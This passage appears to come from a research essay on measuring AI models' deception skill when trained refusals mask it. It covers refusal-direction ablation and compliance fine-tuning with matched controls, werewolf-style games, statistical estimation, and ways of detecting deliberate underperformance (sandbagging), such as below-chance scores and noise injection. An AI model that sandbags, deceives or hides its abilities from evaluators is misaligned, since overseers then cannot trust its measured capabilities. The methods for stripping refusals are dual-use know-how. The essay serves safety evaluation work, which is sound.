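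Wider access also carries risks. A helpful-only model will answer many of the questions that safety training is meant to block, as the biology scores for GPT-4.5 show. The released o3-mini mostly refused when OpenAI gave it the prompts that had drawn the most worrying nuclear answers from the helpful-only version. Someone who stole the helpful-only version wouldn't have to remove any refusals. Every organisation that holds a copy of the weights is another possible target for theft, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

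These risks are much smaller if the developer keeps the helpful-only model on its own computers and lets evaluators send it prompts, because it can then record what they do and cut off access. A deception test doesn't need answers about weapons, and filters are separate from trained refusals, so the developer could provide a helpful-only model with the filters for biology and hacking left on. The evaluators could then run their games without most of the refusals, while the filters would still block many of the most dangerous requests. The filters wouldn't prevent misuse of the model's ability to deceive, but evaluators who only test it against other models have little opportunity for that.

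Ablation and activation readings are harder to offer this way, though a developer could run them for an evaluator who specified the changes and the game. The evaluator would have to trust the developer's work, or at least be able to check it. When METR evaluated GPT-4.5, OpenAI shared some internal results and helped interpret them, and METR considers verifying such results a promising direction for outside evaluation.

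MakeMePay would be a practical place to start because its code is public. An outside evaluator could run it on the released model and compare the score with the developer's. Both runs should use the same version of GPT-4o as the target, since OpenAI says that changes to GPT-4o can alter the results. If the scores disagreed, the evaluator would have good reason to question the developer's helpful-only score as well. If they agreed, the evaluator could ask for transcripts from the released and helpful-only versions and count the refusals, which would supply the attempt rates missing from OpenAI's cards.

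## How a before-and-after test can separate willingness, skill and damage

A released model and its helpful-only version differ in more than refusals, so a difference in their scores could have several explanations. An evaluator with the weights can run a better-controlled experiment by testing several versions of one model on the same deception game, each chosen to test a different explanation. Research on editing activations shows what the controls should look like.

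### Five versions of one model

The evaluator needs five versions of the model: the original, a copy with its refusal direction removed, a copy with a random direction removed, a copy fine-tuned briefly on harmless data, and a copy fine-tuned to comply.

The random deletion tests whether any disturbance to the activations would have changed the score. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), deleting random directions raised the share of harmful requests that the small Qwen3 1.7B answered from 0.22 to 0.45. But deleting even ten random directions did not change how often the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models refused.

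A larger model isn't always safe from this, though. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measures how much more often models claim their own replies than replies that somebody else began for them. In four models, deleting the refusal direction closed this gap further than deleting any of ten random directions did. In Qwen3-14B, deleting random directions closed it about as well. But deleting the refusal direction brought both rates to about 74%, while random deletions left the rate for the model's own replies near 85% and raised the other to 88%. An evaluator should therefore report both rates and the gap between them.

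Deleting one random direction is a weak control because it barely changes the model. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1.7% of its length (1/√3584), and its component along the refusal direction is probably much larger. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) recommends matching edits by how far they shift the model's predictions on neutral text, measured by KL divergence, because two edits of equal size can disturb a model by very different amounts. Its edits added directions rather than deleting them, but the same reasoning applies. An evaluator could delete several random directions at once, enough to match the shift from deleting the refusal direction.

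*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) matched controls this way for seven behaviours in four models. On average, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 and the matched random directions raised it by almost nothing, so a real effect can still be detected against a fair random control.

Deleting random directions as a control only rules out the possibility that any arbitrary change to the model would have the same effect. Luo and colleagues point out that random directions are nearly perpendicular to any concept the model represents, so this control can't show whether the effect comes from removing refusal or a related concept such as caution. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which studies refusals on political topics, also deletes directions for sentiment and formality. In a deception game, it would be useful to delete a direction for confidence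 too.

The harmless fine-tune tests whether further training of any kind would have changed the score, perhaps by getting the model used to a new style of reply. Its examples should match the compliance examples in number, length and format, and neither set should contain lies or game transcripts. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, so this model's attempt rate must also be measured. If it attempts more lies than before, subtracting its gain in score from the compliance-trained model's gain will understate the effect of removing refusals.

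### Running the games

Only one player should change between versions. If every player lost its refusals, the liar might do better because its listeners had become more gullible.

*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) compares two models playing as werewolves by measuring how the same GPT-4o opponents act against each. The Witch, who can poison one player, poisoned innocent villagers at a rate of 48% against the better-trained model and 32% against the other. The Seer, who can check a player's role, found werewolves at nearly the same rate against both (57.4% and 60.4%). The better-trained model was apparently good at casting suspicion on others but only slightly better at avoiding it, which a win rate would not show.

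The mix of roles should also stay the same. *WOLF* (2025) always uses two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. The Seer is probably the best honest role for comparison, because it has private information and must convince doubtful players, while a Villager can do fairly well by saying little.

A model assigned a deceptive role may not attempt to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels the speaker's role and the truth of each statement separately, and its Werewolf data include 1,673 statements from the deceiving side in which a judge found no falsehood. The researchers balanced the categories, so this figure doesn't measure how often werewolves tell the truth. A true statement can still mislead, so truth labels alone aren't enough to measure the attempt rate.

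Game software can hide refusals. In *Game Arena* (2026), a Werewolf player forfeits its turn if the software repeatedly fails to parse its replies. A model that writes "I'd rather not do this" instead of a valid move could therefore appear in the records as a player who passed. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the raw replies.

A few standard benchmarks aren't enough to check general ability. Raj chose edits that kept estimated losses on three benchmarks within three percentage points, but the same edits lowered scores on the arithmetic test GSM8K by about ten points on average. Most of the individual losses couldn't be confirmed because the test used only 64 questions. Checking that a model follows instructions isn't enough either. Fafuła found that the original and ablated Qwen models filled in the required fields equally well, although their stock-market bets differed. The evaluator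 should test the abilities the game requires, such as remembering who accused whom and finishing a turn.

### A worked example

Suppose refusals earn nothing and the five versions produce these invented results:

| Version | Attempt rate | Success when attempting | Wins as deceiver | Wins in honest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Refusal direction deleted | 80% | 40% | 32% | 46% |
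| Random direction deleted | 38% | 50% | 19% | 48% |
| Harmless fine-tune | 50% | 50% | 25% | 51% |
| Compliance fine-tune | 90% | 50% | 45% | 54% |

Deleting the refusal direction raises wins as the deceiver by 12 points. Wins in the honest role, where there should be little to refuse, fall by 4. If the deletion damaged the model's play equally in both roles, the deceiver would have dropped from 20% to 16% without any change in refusals. It reached 32% instead, so the estimated effect of removing refusals is

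(32 − 20) − (46 − 50) = 12 + 4 = 16 points

The same calculation gives 1 point for the random deletion, so disturbance alone explains little of the 16. It gives 21 points for the compliance fine-tune and 4 for the harmless one, a difference of 17. Deletion and fine-tuning have different side effects, so the rough agreement between their estimates makes it more likely that both reflect the loss of refusals.

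After the deletion, the model tries to deceive twice as often but succeeds in only 40% of its attempts, down from 50%. In the honest role, it lost 8% of its wins, and the same proportional loss would have lowered its success at deception only to 46%. The other six points could have been lost because the games it used to refuse are harder, because its new lies are half-hearted, or because the deletion hurts lying more than honest play.

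Subtracting one change from the other also makes the estimate noisier. With 100 independent games per version in each role, the standard error is about 6 points for the 12-point gain and about 9 for the 16-point estimate, so neither would be convincing. With 400 games, the error for the 16-point estimate falls to just under 5 points. Games that share a scenario aren't independent, so the evaluator should treat each scenario as a single unit when calculating the error, much as Fafuła did with weeks of trading.

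### When damage differs between the roles

The 16-point figure depends on the assumption that damage lowers both roles' scores by the same number of points. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they compare a region that adopts a policy with one that doesn't. They assume that without the policy, both regions would have changed by the same amount.

There are good reasons to doubt that the damage affects both roles equally. A deceiver has to remember both the truth and the false story, so weaker reasoning may hurt the deceiver more. If the damage lowered the deceiver's score by 8 points, the effect of removing refusals would be 20 points. If it didn't lower the score at all, because the honest role depends more on working out who is lying, the effect would be the raw 12 points.

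A model may also refuse some actions in the honest role, such as accusing another player or voting someone out. Removing those refusals would help it win honestly, and subtracting that improvement would then remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

Even if the honest score doesn't change, removing refusals may still have damaged the model. *Negative controls*, an article on similar comparisons in epidemiology, warns that opposing biases can cancel out. For example, the honest player might win some games by speaking more boldly but lose just as many by reasoning less well. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state in advance which bias they expect and its direction, which makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

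The result also depends on the scale used to measure damage, because the win rate of a role that wins half its games can fall further than that of a role that wins a fifth. The table shows what the example implies under three definitions of "equal damage".

| Assumption about damage | Expected deceiver wins without a change in refusals | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss in points | 16.0% | 16.0 points |
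| Same proportional loss | 18.4% | 13.6 points |
| Same change in log odds | 17.6% | 14.4 points |

Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* advises researchers to consider which scale they mean when outcomes are yes or no. The conclusion here holds on all three scales, but a conclusion based on a gain of two or three points might not.

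The choice of scale can matter more for scores in dollars, as in MakeMePay. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the parallel-trends assumption holds on every scale essentially only in special cases, such as when treatment is assigned at random or when outcomes wouldn't have changed without it. A deceiver and an honest player aren't random samples of the same role, so an evaluator would have to justify the scale they chose.

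### Strategies from the prompt and strategies from the model

If a model deceives more after its refusals are removed, it may have devised the lies itself, or it may only have stopped refusing to follow a strategy in its instructions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) offers a causal framework for separating these cases.

Its main example is a simulated trader that has profited from a secret tip and must tell its manager whether it had inside information. The first of three prompts gives only the role. The second adds a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, and the third also supplies a tactic, crediting public analysis and leaving out the tip. The preference for concealment was higher with the third prompt than with the second, by about 48 percentage points in a Gemma model and 24 in a Qwen model. The difference remained large when the models reasoned first.

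An evaluator could run all five versions under each kind of prompt. If the ablated model deceives more only when the prompt supplies the tactic, the deletion has revealed that the model is willing to carry out a plan. If it also deceives more when the prompt gives only the role and goal, that would show it can produce a plan that the prompt didn't contain. The framework doesn't settle whether the model learned that plan from its training data. Many hidden-role games include an instruction for the deceiver to conceal its identity, so winning them is better evidence that a model can carry out a deception than that it can invent one.

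The framework also helps separate lies from careless errors, which matters because removing refusals can make a model less accurate. In the trading example, careless errors should be about equally common whether or not the manager already knows about the tip. But concealment was more common when the manager didn't know, by 33 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The size of this difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. In Gemma it was 59 points with one type of wording and 8 with the opposite type, so an evaluator would need to use both.

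A model can also make a false statement by chance. It usually picks each word at random according to its calculated probabilities, so it can produce a lie even when it rated the truth as more likely. An evaluator who has the weights can read those probabilities before the word is picked. With or without the weights, all five versions should use the same sampling settings.

A model's answer when asked afterwards whether it was holding back is poor evidence. When the experimenters told models to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", the models' answers to later questions were spread across all the options, because they hadn't chosen a particular number. Once an answer was in the conversation, the models' explanations fitted it. A model's account of why it didn't lie could be made up afterwards in the same way.

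### What stays unknown without the weights

Model A, from the first example, attempts 31% of runs and succeeds in 60% of those. With prompts alone and refusals scored as zero, an evaluator can tell only that its success rate would be between 0.186 and 0.876 if it attempted every run. The exact rate is 0.186 + 0.69*u*, where *u* is the unknown share of refused runs it would have won if it had tried.

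The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of calculation for surveys in which some participants can't be traced. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes his example, in which researchers want to know how many homeless people have a home six months later but can find only some of them. Anywhere from none to all of the missing people might have homes.

More games don't narrow this range, because its width is the refusal rate, but assumptions about the refused runs can. If those runs were no easier than the accepted ones, the upper limit would fall to 0.60. If they were exactly as easy, the answer would be 0.60, but the data can't test that assumption.

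A better prompt could also narrow the range. If rewording the task raised attempts to 80%, and 45% of those succeeded, the range would shrink to between 0.36 and 0.56. This works only if the new wording leaves the game equally hard and doesn't suggest a good lie.

The range also assumes that the model does its best whenever it takes part. If it sometimes underperforms without saying so, its true ability could be above the range's upper limit. A multiple-choice score well below chance would suggest that a model knows the right answers and is avoiding them, but *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deliberate underperformance in a series of scores. The test relies on simplified assumptions about when an agent would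 hold back, which may not apply to a trained reluctance to lie.

### Which conclusions the results permit

With the weights, an evaluator can compare the actual results with the patterns below. Each row describes a change from the original model.

| Result after removing refusals | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stay high, wins don't change | Open refusals weren't causing the low score | Quiet holding back, or a lack of skill |
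| Attempts stay low | The change didn't remove this reluctance | How well the model can deceive |
| Attempts and wins rise, success per attempt and honest play hold steady | Refusals were lowering the score | Whether the model could do better still |
| Attempts rise, wins don't | Greater willingness wasn't enough to win more | Harder games, half-hearted lies, or damage |
| Success per attempt rises, honest play doesn't | The altered model lies more effectively | Whether it had held back or gained the skill from the change |
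| Wins rise in both roles | The altered model plays better in general | How much of the gain is specific to deception |
| Losses in both roles and on ability tests | The change damaged the model | Almost everything about its original skill |
| Random deletion or harmless training has the same effect | The effect isn't specific to the intended change | Whether refusal contributed at all |

A rise in score after refusals are removed is more informative than no rise. If the altered model wins more often in a sound test, and the gain repeats in new games, the first score underestimated what someone with the weights could achieve, even if the alteration taught the model something.

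A score that doesn't rise doesn't prove that the skill is absent. The evaluator might have deleted the wrong direction, or damage to the model might have cancelled the gain. A mechanism unrelated to refusal could also be hiding the skill, as in the locked models of Taylor and colleagues. The test may also have been too small. If the true win rates were 20% and 32%, a test with 100 games per version would find a statistically significant rise only about half the time.

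Adding random noise to the weights may help when nothing else raises the score. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* explains that a model at the limit of its ability should get steadily worse as the noise increases, whereas one that is underperforming on purpose often improves at first. An early improvement would be a reason to investigate further, but its absence wouldn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

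The evaluator can also check that the experiment can detect a hidden skill. Luo and colleagues tried their method on a case where it ought to succeed, steering a model from English into French, because a negative result means little until the method has worked somewhere. For deception, the evaluator could take a model with a known win rate, train a copy to decline the game, and see whether removing refusals restores the original rate. If it doesn't, the evaluator can learn very little from an unchanged score in another model. If the rate is restored, such a score makes it less likely that open refusals were hiding much skill, but that model could still be holding back in some other way.
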